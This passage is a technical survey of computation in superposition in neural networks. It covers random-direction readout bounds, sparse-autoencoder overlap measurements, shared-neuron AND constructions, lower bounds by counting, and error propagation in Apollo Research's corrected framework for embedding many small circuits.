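Experiments with decoders outside the network suggest that some trained activations hold more than a one-step decoder recovers. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, compared several kinds of sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions, by measuring how much the original model's loss rose when the reconstructions replaced its activations. For the image model CLIP, the loss rose by 0.056 with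 a one-step decoder and by 0.020 with one that subtracted features one at a time. For the language model Qwen3-4B, it rose by 0.100 and 0.041, but a different iterative method with 16 rounds did worse than the one-step decoder, at 0.132. These results don't show that circuits inside either model decode in this way.

### Giving up uniformity

A high-probability guarantee can use the cancellation that a uniform one has to ignore. Vompa considers directions drawn independently and uniformly at random, and asks how often projection reads every feature to within ε. Two random directions in d dimensions have an overlap of typical size 1/√d and random sign. The cross-talk from k active features therefore has a typical size of at most √(k/d), and large deviations are exponentially rare. The probability that a given readout is off by t or more is at most

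2 exp(−d t² / (2k))

Adding this probability over all n readouts gives a sufficient width, in the absence of other noise, of

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2n/p)

where p is the permitted probability that any readout errs by ε or more. Width now grows linearly with k instead of quadratically. For n = 65,536 and ε = 0.5, the widths compare as follows.

| Active features k | Least width at which the Welch bound allows kμ ≤ 0.5 | Width at which random directions provably meet kμ < 0.5 | Width for a high-probability guarantee, p = 1% |
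|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 17,700 | 1,300 |
| 33 | 4,100 | 193,000 | 4,300 |
| 100 | 24,800 | 1,770,000 | 13,100 |

Widths above 65,536 are unnecessary because each feature could then have its own dimension. Giving up uniformity therefore reduces the required width by a factor of about 13 at k = 10, but only about 5 at k = 100, compared with the uniform guarantee for random directions. The Welch column is a lower limit that may not be achievable. Uniformity could therefore require less extra width at these sizes than the random construction implies.

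The example layer, with a width of 4,096, is too narrow for the high-probability guarantee at k = 100, although typical cross-talk is only about 0.15. An error of 0.5 is a little more than three times the typical size and, under a normal approximation, has a probability of about 0.14% per readout. Over 65,536 readouts, this gives about 90 errors on an ordinary input. For a circuit that reads only two features, the chance that either is off by 0.5 is about 0.3%. A proof about one circuit can add up the error probabilities for only the features it reads, which gives a much smaller total than adding them up over the whole layer.

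The probability in Vompa's theorem is taken over the random directions as well as the input. For any particular set of active features, most random choices of directions work, but the theorem does not guarantee that any single choice works for every set. Still, if p is 0.0001 and the active features are chosen independently of the directions, at least 99% of random choices of directions fail on at most 1% of inputs. The theorem does not cover a trained network, which has one set of directions that training has adapted to the data.

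The theorem's noise assumptions are also optimistic. The theorem models anything in an activation beyond the listed features as independent, zero-mean noise whose size must shrink slowly as n grows. A proof about real weights cannot make these assumptions about the unexplained part of an activation.

Vompa simulated 40,000 trials for each combination of active features (up to 24), total features (up to 4,096) and dimensions (up to 512). An estimate based on the normal distribution came close to the observed failure rates as failures became rare. The comparison used only settings with at least 100 failures, so it could not check failure rates below 0.25%. Estimates of rarer failure rates depend on the theorem and its assumption about the directions.

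Training may itself settle near the smaller scale. In a toy model, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that the width a network needs to represent every feature grows like k log(n/k), where k is the average number of active features. It also links this width to the point at which a single thresholding step can no longer decode a fixed set of directions. Training minimises average loss, so the rare, unfavourable combinations of features that would require more width have little effect on it.

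### Overlaps in trained networks

Random directions are close to the Welch floor, so closeness to it is weak evidence that training arranges features efficiently, though researchers have sometimes relied on it. Borobia and colleagues showed this by measuring the average squared cross-talk left by the best linear readout of each set of directions and dividing it by the floor. Seven random sets, with between 4.5 and 85.3 features per dimension, gave ratios from 1.0000 to 1.0005.

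Even a ratio of exactly 1 does little to limit the worst case. If 4,096 directions at right angles each represent 16 features, the average squared overlap of the 65,536 features is exactly at the floor, but μ is 1, and no decoder can tell apart features that share a direction. Certifying a circuit requires knowing the large overlaps in its own rows of the table, which an average can hide.

The team examined 40 published sets of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders trained on language models and 16 from the weights of a hybrid language model. All 40 had more cross-talk than random directions of the same shape, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The largest excess was about 20% in squared cross-talk, or about 10% in its typical size. Autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of one model gave ratios of 1.0038 to 1.0065, below those from the trained model at all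 ten layers compared. Most of the excess in that model therefore came from what the network had learned. This evidence comes from a single pair of models, and an autoencoder's directions are only estimates of the network's features.

The excess arises because features are treated unevenly. Each feature has a score between 0 and 1, called its leverage, and the scores add up to d. If feature i has leverage hᵢ, the squared responses of its best linear readout to all other features add up to 1/hᵢ − 1. With 16 features per dimension, the average leverage is 1/16, and a feature with that leverage has a total of 15, the same as in the impossibility calculation above. A feature with a dimension to itself has leverage 1 and no cross-talk. Leverage varied much more in the trained sets than in the random ones, so the amount of cross-talk a circuit receives depends on which features it reads.

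Worst-case tests separated the trained sets from the random ones more clearly than the averages did. For each trained set, Borobia and colleagues computed a number of active features at which there is certain to be at least one feature that no linear readout with a threshold can detect correctly in every combination of active features. This number ranged from 13 to 45 and was 4 to 40 lower than for the matching random directions. At the numbers of active features these autoencoders normally use, the same test ruled out correct detection in every combination for essentially every feature, even with random directions. The failures need particular combinations of features, and the test does not measure whether those combinations occur in text.

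The team trained small networks with two features per dimension and solved the linear programme for each feature. A feature is readable only while the number of active features stays below the programme's result for it. The limit for each network, which is the lowest result among its features, grew slowly with width.

| Width d | Trained, fourth-power loss | Random directions | Trained, squared loss |
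|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 1.1 |

For random directions, the limit stays close to 0.44 times √d, as expected if width must rise with the square of k. Training with a fourth-power loss, which heavily penalizes large errors, improved the limit at every width, but its ratio to the limit for random directions fell from 1.42 to 1.18. Training on ordinary squared error removed almost all of the margin. At widths of 100 and above, the worst feature was readable when it was the only active one, but not when two could be active.

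## Computing with shared neurons in one layer

For a fixed number of active features, the width a layer needs to store n features grows only with the logarithm of n. Computing new features seems to take far more neurons. One neuron can compute the AND of two features with values 0 or 1, as ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), so a layer that uses a separate neuron for every pair among 65,536 features needs about 2.1 billion neurons. A layer with fewer neurons has to use each one for many pairs, so each neuron's output mixes the results for those pairs.

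### Reading an AND from shared neurons

Hänni and colleagues show that features can share neurons when few features are active. In their construction, described earlier, each of the n features connects to each of the d neurons independently with probability p, and every connection has weight 1. Each neuron sums the features connected to it, adds a bias of −1 and applies a ReLU. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair estimates their AND. On average, p²d neurons are connected to both features 1 and 2. Suppose m other active features are also connected to one of these neurons.

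| Features 1 and 2 | Correct output | Neuron's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 1 | 1 + m | m |
| One active | 0 | m | m |
| Neither active | 0 | m − 1, or 0 if m = 0 | At most m |

Cross-talk therefore only pushes the readout up. The share of feature j is the fraction of the pair's neurons that also receive feature j. Averaging m over the pair's neurons gives the sum of the shares of the other active features, and the readout error is at most this sum. With at most k active features, the worst input activates one member of the pair and the k − 1 features with the largest shares.

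The expected share of any feature is p, so a small p keeps the error small. But if p is too small, hardly any neuron receives both members of a pair. Hänni and colleagues set p to log² n/√d. Each pair then has about log⁴ n neurons in common at any layer width, and the shares shrink as the layer widens.

Because the connections are random, feature 5 might happen to reach half of the neurons that features 1 and 2 share. The number of shared neurons that also receive feature 5 behaves like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. By the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for such counts, the probability that this number far exceeds its average falls exponentially as the average grows. There are only about n³/2 ways to choose a pair and a third feature, so a modest increase in width makes it likely that none of them has such a large overlap.

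By this argument, five million neurons are enough to compute every AND to within 0.5 when n = 65,536 and k = 10, if each neuron receives 2.5% of the features. Every pair of features then shares about 3,100 neurons. With a probability of about 99%, no third feature reaches as many as 1/18 of the neurons shared by any pair, so nine other active features add an error of less than 0.5. They typically add about 0.23. The layer has about 430 times fewer neurons than the 2.1 billion ANDs it computes, but 76 times as many neurons as input features.

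### What the theorem promises

The theorem is that, for fixed k and large n, some one-layer network with a width of order log⁸ n/ε² allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND to within ε, on every input with at most k active features. It does not specify the constants. At n = 65,536, log⁸ n is about 230 million, so the direct calculation above is much more favourable than the formula. Hänni and colleagues ignore powers of log n throughout, which keeps their proofs short.

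The proof first shows that, for any given k-sparse input, the random wiring fails with a probability that shrinks faster than every power of 1/n. Fewer than n^k inputs have exactly k active features, so for fixed k the probability of failing on at least one of them also tends to zero, and some wiring must work for all of them. Hänni and colleagues note that the argument still works if k grows like a power of log n. The theorem shows only that a suitable wiring exists and does not identify one.

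The same layer can compute more than ANDs of pairs. If a neuron's bias is −(r − 1), it responds only when at least r of its features are active, and averaging the outputs of such neurons gives the AND of r features. Any yes-or-no function of a few features is a weighted sum of ANDs. For example, the exclusive or of features 1 and 2 is f₁ + f₂ − 2(f₁ AND f₂). One layer can therefore compute any small circuit, but the errors in the ANDs add up, and the required width grows exponentially with the depth of the circuit.

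Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias allows the same readouts. A simplified version with weights of +1 and −1 shows why. The readout for the AND of features 1 and 2 is the average output of the neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign, minus the average output of the neurons where the signs differ. If only feature 1 is active, half the neurons in each group output 1 and the rest output 0, so the difference is zero. If both are active, the same-sign neurons have inputs of 2 or −2 and output 1 on average, while the others output 0, so the difference is 1. A third active feature reduces this difference to 0.5, so the readout has to be rescaled for the number of active features.

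Even an untrained layer allows these readouts, so being able to read an AND from some direction does not show that the network uses that AND.

### When the input features already overlap

In the construction above, each input feature has its own coordinate. Published widths differ for inputs that are already in superposition. The abstract of Hänni and colleagues' paper gives n^(2/3), but their theorem for one layer gives √n/ε² for every k-sparse input with k fixed, both up to powers of log n. The exponent 2/3 appears in a theorem only for deep circuits, where the width is n^(2/3)k² and the guarantee leaves out a negligible fraction of inputs.

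A rough count of the noise gives the larger exponent. With the wiring above, a neuron adds up about n/√d readouts. For fixed k, each readout has an error of about 1/√d with a random sign, so the total noise is about √n/d^(3/4). This is small only when d is well above n^(2/3). The proof sketch for the √n theorem uses the same wiring but does not show how it avoids this noise.

The result on random weights also supports the smaller width, but with a different argument. If exactly k features are active, with k fixed, n can be any fixed power of d, and the error still shrinks like 1/√d up to powers of log d. For large enough n, a width of n^(1/10) would therefore suffice. The same holds when the number of active features varies between inputs if the network has three layers, because the extra layers can adjust all activation vectors to the same length.

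### What it costs to choose the outputs

A network rarely needs the AND of every pair. It needs particular ANDs, in places where later layers can find them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit consider a fixed architecture that can compute any ordered list of n′ pairwise ANDs, depending only on how its weights are set. They prove that, for almost all such lists, the weights need at least on the order of n′ log n′ bits.

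The lower bound comes from counting the n′! orders in which a network could output the ANDs of n′ fixed pairs. For each pair, there is a test input that activates only its two members, and the network's responses to these n′ inputs show which order it follows. Different orders therefore require different weights. Weights described by B bits can take at most 2^B settings, so B must be at least log₂(n′!), which is roughly n′ log₂ n′.

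If the network consists of a constant number of square d × d weight matrices with a constant number of bits per weight, it has on the order of d² bits. It follows that

d ≥ (a constant) × √(n′ log n′)

Equivalently, d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d outputs. This limit does not apply to storage. Adler and Shavit prove the same bound for reordering features, a task that involves no logic. The limit therefore comes from routing information to the right place, and a better nonlinearity would not remove it.

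For n′ = 65,536, log₂(n′!) is about 954,000 bits, so a single square matrix of 8-bit weights needs a width of at least 346. Under the same counting bound, one such matrix with a width of 4,096 could compute at most about 6 million ANDs. The bound is weak at these sizes, and cross-talk may impose a much stricter limit.

Allowing the network to be wrong on a fraction ε of the test inputs, where ε is below one half, does not change the asymptotic growth of the required number of bits. Adler and Shavit select a collection of orders in which any two differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the test inputs. The network's responses are then closest to only one order and still identify it. At ε = 0.1, the requirement for n′ = 65,536 falls from 954,000 bits to about 746,000. The choice of test inputs matters because, if n′ is a small fraction of all possible pairs, every output should be 0 on most inputs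 with two active features, and a network that always outputs 0 would score well without computing anything.

The universal AND layer computes about n²/2 outputs with far fewer neurons than √(n′ log n′). This is consistent with the counting bound, which applies only when the weights must specify one of many possible tasks. Computing the AND of every pair in one fixed order is a single task. When another layer selects some of the ANDs and arranges them, its weights have to record that choice.

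The bound thus applies to an architecture that can be set up for any task in a family, and a particular task may have a much shorter description. The bound also depends on the order of the outputs. If a network only has to compute the right set of ANDs in any order, and may make errors on up to an eighth of the test inputs, the proved requirement drops to on the order of n′ bits. Applying the result to one trained network would need a further argument, since training has already fixed the function it computes.

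### A construction close to the bound

Adler and Shavit also design a network that computes any chosen list of n′ pairwise ANDs with on the order of √n′ · log n′ neurons, which is within a factor of √log n′ of their lower bound. Both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition, and the outputs are exactly correct on every input with at most two active features.

Each input feature is stored as a random set of about log n neurons. The designer also gives each output a random set of about log n′ neurons, called its channel. The computation for one AND then runs as follows:

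1. A weight matrix estimates each input feature by averaging the neurons that store it, and writes the estimate into the channel of every output that uses it.
2. A bias of −1 and a ReLU leave a value near 1 in a channel only if both of its inputs are present.
3. Another matrix averages each channel and writes the result into a new random set of neurons, ready for the next layer.
4. A few ReLUs turn small leftover values into exactly 0 and values near 1 into exactly 1.

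The designer multiplies the averaging and writing matrices together in advance to get a single d × d matrix, so the network never holds the length-n vector of estimates from the first step.

The universal construction assigns neurons to inputs, and a pair uses whichever neurons its members happen to share. This construction assigns neurons to outputs instead, which works while each input feeds few outputs. An input that feeds t outputs reaches about t log n′ neurons, so two active inputs share about (t log n′)²/d neurons by chance. At a width of √n′ · log n′ and t = n′^(1/4), that is about log n′ neurons, as many as one channel contains. These chance overlaps are spread over many channels, so averaging still removes them. With a larger t, there would be too many.

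For inputs that feed more than n′^(1/4) outputs, Adler and Shavit go back to assigning neurons to inputs. There can be at most 2n′^(3/4) of these heavily used inputs, because n′ ANDs have only 2n′ input slots. ANDs that combine a heavily used input with a lightly used one need a separate design, with an extra gate that detects when two heavily used inputs are active together.

The random choices occasionally produce a network that does not work, so Adler and Shavit run the finished network on every pair of active inputs and start again if any result is wrong. For n = 65,536, this means about 2.1 billion runs. A network that passes is correct on all the inputs that the guarantee covers, because the test is exhaustive.

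The restriction to two active features is hard to relax. For k active features, the general construction multiplies the width by a factor of order k·2^k·log n, and k·2^k alone is 10,240 when k = 10. Removing the limit altogether is probably impossible. Ryan Williams pointed out to Adler and Shavit that if one layer could compute pairwise ANDs on every input with even slightly fewer neurons than outputs, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. Computer scientists widely assume this conjecture, which implies that no algorithm can find two orthogonal vectors in a long list much faster than checking every pair.

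### Exact thresholds for a whole family of gates

The results so far do not determine their constants. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) determines them exactly for random inputs and random directions when n and k are large. In its setup, a vector of width d stores n features along random Gaussian directions, and a random set of k features is active. A separate unit for each pair of features adds their two readouts and compares the sum with a threshold. Since no two pairs share a unit, all the cross-talk enters through the readouts.

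The required width depends on what counts as success and on where the threshold is. The table gives this width as a multiple of k log n.

| Requirement | Threshold on the sum | k far smaller than any power of n | n = k⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong outputs tends to 0 | 1.5 | 16 | 20 |
| Every output right, with probability tending to 1 | 1.5 | 8 | 18 |
| Expected number of wrong outputs tends to 0 | Best choice | 4 | 13.3 |
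| Every output right, with probability tending to 1 | Best choice | 2 | 12.5 |

The constant 16 comes from estimating how often gates fail. Each readout has cross-talk of typical size √(k/d), so the sum of two readouts has a variance of about 2k/d. When exactly one feature of a pair is present, the sum should be 1, and the gate fails if cross-talk raises it by 0.5, which happens with probability roughly exp(−d/(16k)). About kn pairs have exactly one active member, so the expected number of failures is about kn · exp(−d/(16k)), which tends to zero once d exceeds 16k log(kn). When k is tiny compared with n, log(kn) is close to log n.

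Moving the threshold helps because the two kinds of error are not equally common. Only about k²/2 pairs have both features present, far fewer than the kn pairs with one. Pairs with one feature present therefore need a wider margin, which puts the best threshold close to 2. This raises their margin from 0.5 to almost 1, and because the required width is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, the width falls by a factor of nearly four.

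These savings are much smaller when k is a sizeable power of n. With 65,536 features and 16 active, n equals k⁴, and the four widths are about 3,550, 3,190, 2,360 and 2,220. These are leading-order estimates, and at small sizes the true transition is gradual. Placing the threshold well still matters. Li and colleagues simulated 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, at a width somewhat above what the best threshold requires. Every output was right in 3,984 of 4,096 trials with a well-placed threshold, but in only 2 with a threshold of 1.5.

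A decoder can compute an AND with less width by comparing each readout with its own threshold and rounding it to 0 or 1 before combining the results. At n = k⁴, reading every feature correctly this way takes a width of 4.5 k log n, compared with 12.5 k log n for gates that add the raw readouts directly. Rounding first keeps two errors from adding up, and the error-correction layers in deep constructions use the same idea.

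### Why errors come in bursts

When k is far smaller than any power of n, making the expected number of errors go to zero takes twice the width needed to get every output right with high probability. The factor of two arises because the gates share readouts. About kn gates have one active member, but they are built from only k readouts of active features and n − k readouts of inactive ones, so one bad readout can make many gates fail together.

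With a width of 12 k log n and a threshold of 1.5, a given active readout is 0.25 too high with probability about n^(−3/8). When this happens, about n^(5/8) inactive readouts are also 0.25 too high, and each of them forms a failing gate with the active readout. The probability that this happens for at least one of the k active features is about k·n^(−3/8), which tends to zero. But the expected number of errors it causes is about k·n^(1/4), which grows without limit.

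A verifier who has a failure probability for each circuit can add them up to get an upper bound on the probability that at least one circuit in the layer fails. The sum is the expected number of failing circuits, and the bound holds however the failures depend on one another. When failures come in bursts, the bound is still valid but can be pessimistic, because the sum can be large even when the probability of any failure is small.

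Li and colleagues' thresholds show how much width the method can waste. With a threshold of 1.5, the waste is a factor of 2 for pairwise ANDs when k is tiny, and for ANDs of r features the factor approaches r. At n = k⁴ the waste is only 11%, or 7% with the best threshold. If no two circuits share a feature, no width is wasted, because the circuits' failures are then nearly independent. In the intermediate case where each active feature has its own set of partners, sharing reduces the required width only once the sets have more than k members.

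Bursts also make a low failure probability less reassuring. If a second circuit checks the first but uses the same bad readout, it gives little protection, and multiplying the two failure probabilities would greatly underestimate the chance that both fail.

The thresholds assume random directions and inputs that do not depend on those directions. Li and colleagues leave open what happens with learned or correlated directions. The results for the expected number of errors also rule out improvement by any gate whose weights are set from the directions of its own features. The results for getting every output right cover only rules in which all gates use the same weights and threshold, so it is still an open question whether individually tuned gates could do better.

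### What a verifier can check in one layer

When a designer has chosen a one-layer network's weights, theory guarantees error bounds that hold for every input with few active features. These bounds are easy to check for a given wiring of the universal AND layer. For features 1 and 2, the verifier lists the neurons that receive both, finds the share of them that also receives each remaining feature, and adds up the k − 1 largest shares. The total is the exact worst-case error over all k-sparse inputs. An earlier example showed that measuring one interfering feature at a time can miss errors that appear only when two are active together. This method avoids that problem because it counts connections, including those to neurons that a single interfering feature would leave silent.

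This check covers one AND at a time, but the contract it supports must cover many more than two features. In the layer with five million neurons, each neuron receives about 1,640 features, and the neurons of one pair together receive all 65,536. If the inputs are themselves noisy readouts, the contract must limit the error of every one. A verifier who knows only that each error is at most δ must allow for all the errors in a neuron's input having the same sign, which would shift that input by 1,640δ. Keeping this shift below 0.1 requires δ to be under 0.00006, whereas a separate AND gate that reads only its own two features tolerates a δ of 0.25. Sharing neurons therefore saves width but requires a far stricter assumption about the rest of the network.

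The quick check relies on every connection having weight 1 and every error having the same sign. If weights have both signs, as in a layer with random or trained weights, the most harmful set of k features may not be the k features that are most harmful individually. The verifier would then have to search over sets of features or accept a looser bound. Running the layer on every input is feasible for two active features among 65,536, but for ten there are about 4 × 10⁴¹ inputs.

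## How cross-talk grows over several layers and what stops it

In a deep network, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so cross-talk that is harmless in one layer can grow large enough to do harm in a later one. Suppose the first layer leaves an error of 0.09 in each readout and every later layer doubles the error it receives. By the fifth layer the error is about 1.4, larger than a signal of 1. A bound on the error in one layer is therefore of little use for a ten-layer circuit unless something reduces the error along the way.

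### Many small circuits in one network

The AND gates in the previous section were one layer deep. To study deeper computation, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposed a framework in 2024 for packing many small neural networks into a larger one. In August 2025 it added a notice that some of the mathematics was wrong and pointed readers to a corrected version, which works as follows.

There are T small circuits, each a ReLU network with w neurons per layer. The large network has d neurons per layer and the same number of layers as the circuits. On any input at most z circuits are active, and all the neurons of an inactive circuit should be zero. The running example has d = 1,000, w = 4, T = 1,000 and z = 2. Together the circuits have 4,000 neurons per layer, four times as many as the large network, so only 250 circuits would fit if each had its own neurons.

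The designer embeds the circuits in each layer in four steps:

1. Split the network's neurons into w blocks, here four blocks of 250. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second neuron into the second block, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit, which tend to be active together, then never share a network neuron.
2. Give each circuit neuron s copies within its block, and choose them so that any two circuits have at most one network neuron in common in each block.
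3. Read a circuit neuron by averaging its s copies.
4. For the next layer, take these averages for each circuit, multiply them by the circuit's own weights and write the results into the circuit's copies there. The network's weight matrix is the sum of these operations over all T circuits.

Under the rule in step 2, an active neuron with value 1 can reach only one of the s copies of another circuit's neuron, so its direct interference moves that neuron's readout by at most 1/s. With z active circuits, the readout moves by at most z/s. This limit holds for every input and depends only on the wiring.

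More copies reduce cross-talk, but their number is limited because no two circuits may use the same pair of network neurons. A neuron with s copies uses s(s − 1)/2 pairs, and a block of 250 neurons has 31,125 pairs. That could be enough for 1,000 circuits with eight copies, which use 28 pairs each, but not with nine, which use 36. With eight copies, two active circuits could move an inactive circuit's readout by at most 0.25.

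### Three sources of error

The overlap error is the cross-talk from step 3. When a circuit is active, its correct values appear in the readouts of circuits that share neurons with it. Two circuits chosen at random share a neuron in a given block with probability about s²w/d, and the shared neuron passes on 1/s of the value. The mean squared error from each active circuit is therefore about w/d, or 0.004 in the example. This doesn't depend on s, so adding copies lowers the largest possible error without changing the typical one. With z active circuits, the typical error is √(zw/d) ≈ 0.09 in an inactive circuit and √((z − 1)w/d) ≈ 0.06 in an active one.

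The propagation error comes from errors already in the previous layer's readouts. The next layer's weights multiply these errors along with the true values and write the results into shared neurons. Inactive circuits do this too, because their weights remain in the matrix. If nothing stopped them, all T circuits would write noise into the layer, and the error in every readout would grow by a factor of about √(Tw/d) per layer. This factor is 2 in the example, and it exceeds 1 whenever the circuits together have more neurons than the network.

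The remaining source is a ReLU that switches on or off when it should not. An estimate that counts the full interference already includes this error, because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. If a neuron's correct input is −0.2 and interference adds 0.3, it outputs 0.1 instead of 0. If its correct input is 0.2 and interference subtracts 0.3, it outputs 0 instead of 0.2. In both cases the output error is smaller than the interference.

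### Through inactive circuits and back

The construction limits propagation by using the flat part of the ReLU. The inputs to an inactive circuit's neurons must stay at or below zero even when its readouts are slightly wrong. A network neuron that serves only inactive circuits then outputs exactly zero, which removes the noise in it. Noise gets through only in neurons that an active circuit is using, since those must carry its signal. For this to help, each circuit must use a small fraction of the layer's neurons.

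The table gives the factor by which an error in one layer carries over to the next, with constants dropped.

| Error in the previous layer | Effect on active circuits | Effect on inactive circuits |
|---|---|---|
| In active circuits | About 1 | √(zw/d) ≈ 0.09 |
| In inactive circuits | √(Tw/d) = 2 | √(zTw²/d²) ≈ 0.18 |

The largest entry is the factor of 2 from inactive to active circuits. In layer 1, active circuits leak an error of about 0.09 into the many inactive ones. In layer 2, the weights of those inactive circuits write the error into neurons that the active circuits are using, where it becomes 2 × 0.09 ≈ 0.18. The formula for this typical error is √(zTw²/d²).

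Noise in the inactive circuits does not build up, because each layer passes on only about a fifth of it. Active circuits keep their existing error and receive a new error of 0.18 in every layer. If these errors are independent, their squares add, and the error in layer l is about √((l − 1)zTw²/d²).

| Layer | All circuits, no suppression | Active circuits, with suppression | Inactive circuits, with suppression |
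|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 46 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

The return path cannot appear in layer 1. The designer chooses how to place the circuits' inputs in the first vector, so that vector contains no errors for the inactive circuits to pass on. An experiment on a network with a single computing layer will therefore miss the largest error, and training such a network will not reward a defence against it. In a preliminary experiment on small trained networks, circuits did not concentrate in small sets of neurons when the network had one computing layer and clean inputs, but they did when the experimenter added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer.

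The 2024 version also left out the return path. It stored each circuit's activations in a random subspace of a shared vector and gave each circuit neuron a number of copies that grew with the logarithm of the layer's width. The proof went layer by layer, arguing that if the vector entering a layer was nearly correct, so was the vector leaving it. But the error formula counted only the leakage of active circuits' activations into other circuits' subspaces. It had no term for the error already present in the incoming vector, which the weights of all T circuits also read. A researcher who repeated the calculation got the same noise for one layer but found that it grew too much from layer to layer. According to the notice from Apollo Research, the mistake did not much change the broad conclusion that the number of circuits can grow with the number of weights in the network, not just the number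 of neurons.

### From typical to worst-case error

A guarantee needs a limit on the largest error. For the corrected version, the designers estimate the largest error over all circuits and all inputs as √(z² log(T) Tw²/d²), which is about 0.67 in the example. The estimate reaches 1, the size of the signal, at about 2,050 circuits, roughly eight times as many as would fit without sharing. In general, the number of circuits at which it reaches 1 is proportional to d²/(z²w²), up to a logarithmic factor.

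To get this estimate, the designers treat the error in each active circuit on each input as a draw from a normal distribution. Two active circuits can be chosen from 1,000 in 499,500 ways, which gives 999,000 draws. The largest of that many normal draws is typically 5.3 times the standard deviation, and 5.3 × 0.18 ≈ 0.94. The formula gives 0.67 because it omits a factor of √2, as formulas that track only growth rates usually do. The factor matters here because an error of 0.94 is nearly as large as the signal. The same calculation gives 1.3 by layer 3.

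The normal distribution is an assumption too. It is plausible because the error is a sum of many small contributions, but the draws share one fixed wiring, so they are not independent. The designers argue that the dependence is weak when z is much smaller than T, but they do not prove a bound that holds for every input.

With six copies per neuron, two random circuits share a neuron about 14% of the time. On average, about 41 routes then lead from an active circuit through an inactive one to a given active circuit in layer 2, and each carries about 1/36 of the signal. If the signs are random, the total cross-talk is typically 0.18 of the signal, as before. If all the signs agree, it is 1.15 times the signal, and a proof that uses only the sizes of the weights has to allow for this larger value. Adding copies reduces the largest direct overlap but makes this bound worse, because the number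 of routes rises faster than the strength of each one falls.

### What the construction assumes

The random signs follow from assuming that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. Circuits that do similar jobs are likely to have similar weights, so the errors they return tend to have the same sign. The sum then grows in proportion to the number of routes rather than the square root of that number.

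The allocation of neurons to circuits can also create correlation. If an inactive circuit shared a neuron with the same active circuit in every layer, it would pick up that circuit's signal in one layer and return it to the same place in the next, so the error would no longer be independent of the signal. The designers therefore randomly shuffle the allocation at every layer. They did not notice that this was necessary until they wrote the code.

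An active circuit must also not amplify errors relative to its own signal. If a circuit multiplied the relative error by 1.5 in each layer, an error of 1% would become 58% after ten layers, even with no interference. The designers left this condition out of their first list and later recognised that the construction had always needed it.

The requirement that inactive circuits ignore small errors affects proofs about single circuits most directly. The contract described earlier limits the cross-talk on the features that one circuit reads. In this construction, that limit holds only while the other circuits stay off when they should. Each circuit's contract therefore also needs a clause requiring its outputs to be exactly zero whenever its inputs are within some tolerance of zero. A verifier can check this clause one circuit at a time, but has to check it for all T circuits before relying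 on the limit for any of them.

### A test with rotations

The designers tested the corrected version on a network whose weights they set by hand. Each circuit rotates a two-coordinate vector in every layer by a fixed angle, chosen at random for that circuit. This task violated two of the assumptions.

A rotation does not ignore small errors, because rotating a small vector gives another small vector and not zero. The designers therefore gave each circuit an on-indicator α, which is 1 when the circuit is active and 0 when it is not. Two neurons per circuit pass the indicator from layer to layer through the function

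ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

The result is exactly 0 when α is below 0.25 and exactly 1 when α is above 0.75, so small errors vanish. One neuron computing ReLU(2α − 1) would take less computation, but it would double any error in an active indicator at every layer.

Each of the other two neurons holds one coordinate u of the rotated vector by computing ReLU(u + 2α − 1). For an active circuit this is u + 1, which is never negative because the vector has length at most 1, and subtracting α in the readout gives u. For an inactive circuit the neuron's input is about −1, so it stays off.

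The rotation circuits are also correlated, because they all treat their indicators the same way. The designers split each circuit's weights into an average over all circuits and an individual remainder. They embedded the average separately and added small negative weights elsewhere to cancel the systematic interference.

The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 circuits of width 4, the most that the allocation method could place with six copies of each circuit neuron. Together the circuits had 2,228 neurons per layer, or about 2.2 for each network neuron. They performed five rotations in a row. For each active circuit, the error was the distance between the vector read from the network and the correct one. Since the correct vector has length 1, an error of 1 or more is no better than always returning the zero vector.

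| Circuits active at once | Rotations for which the average error beats this baseline | Rotations for which every circuit beats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 4 | First 2 |
| 2 | First 3 | First 1 |
| 3 | First 3 | None |

These worst cases come from sampling, so the true ones may be worse. With one active circuit, the designers ran each of the 557 circuits once. With two or three active, they ran 55,700 random combinations, out of about 155,000 possible pairs and 29 million possible triples.

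The measured mean squared error grew faster with depth than the linear growth the theory predicted. With one active circuit, the designers' formula gives an error of about 0.03 at the fifth rotation, but the measured error had reached at least 1 by then. The designers attribute the difference to inactive circuits switching on. Once an inactive circuit's indicator drifts above 0.25, the next layer no longer resets it to zero, and neurons that should be silent start to pass noise. That noise pushes other indicators above 0.25, which activates more neurons. The fraction of active neurons rose above its predicted value, which is consistent with this explanation.

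Theory and measurement agreed well for a single active circuit in the first layer, and more generally while errors were small. The designers say the two agree when T(w/d)² is below about 0.004, but it is 0.009 for the network with 557 circuits. At a width of 1,000, a value of 0.004 corresponds to 250 circuits of width 4, which is also how many would fit without sharing neurons. Sharing allows more circuits only in wider networks. If the same limit applies at a width of 10,000, it would allow 25,000 circuits where 2,500 would fit separately. The test was too small to check this.

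A simpler defence would have worked for this task. The set of active circuits never changes during a run, so the network could store the correct indicators at the start and copy them from layer to layer, which would stop inactive circuits from gradually turning on. The designers decided against this because they wanted a general method, and in a real network, which circuits run later probably depends on what earlier layers compute.

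### Rounding errors away

The rotation network cannot remove cross-talk from the vectors it rotates, because every vector of length 1 is a valid input and there is no fixed set of values to round to. If features are only ever 0 or 1, a network can round them back to those values between computations.

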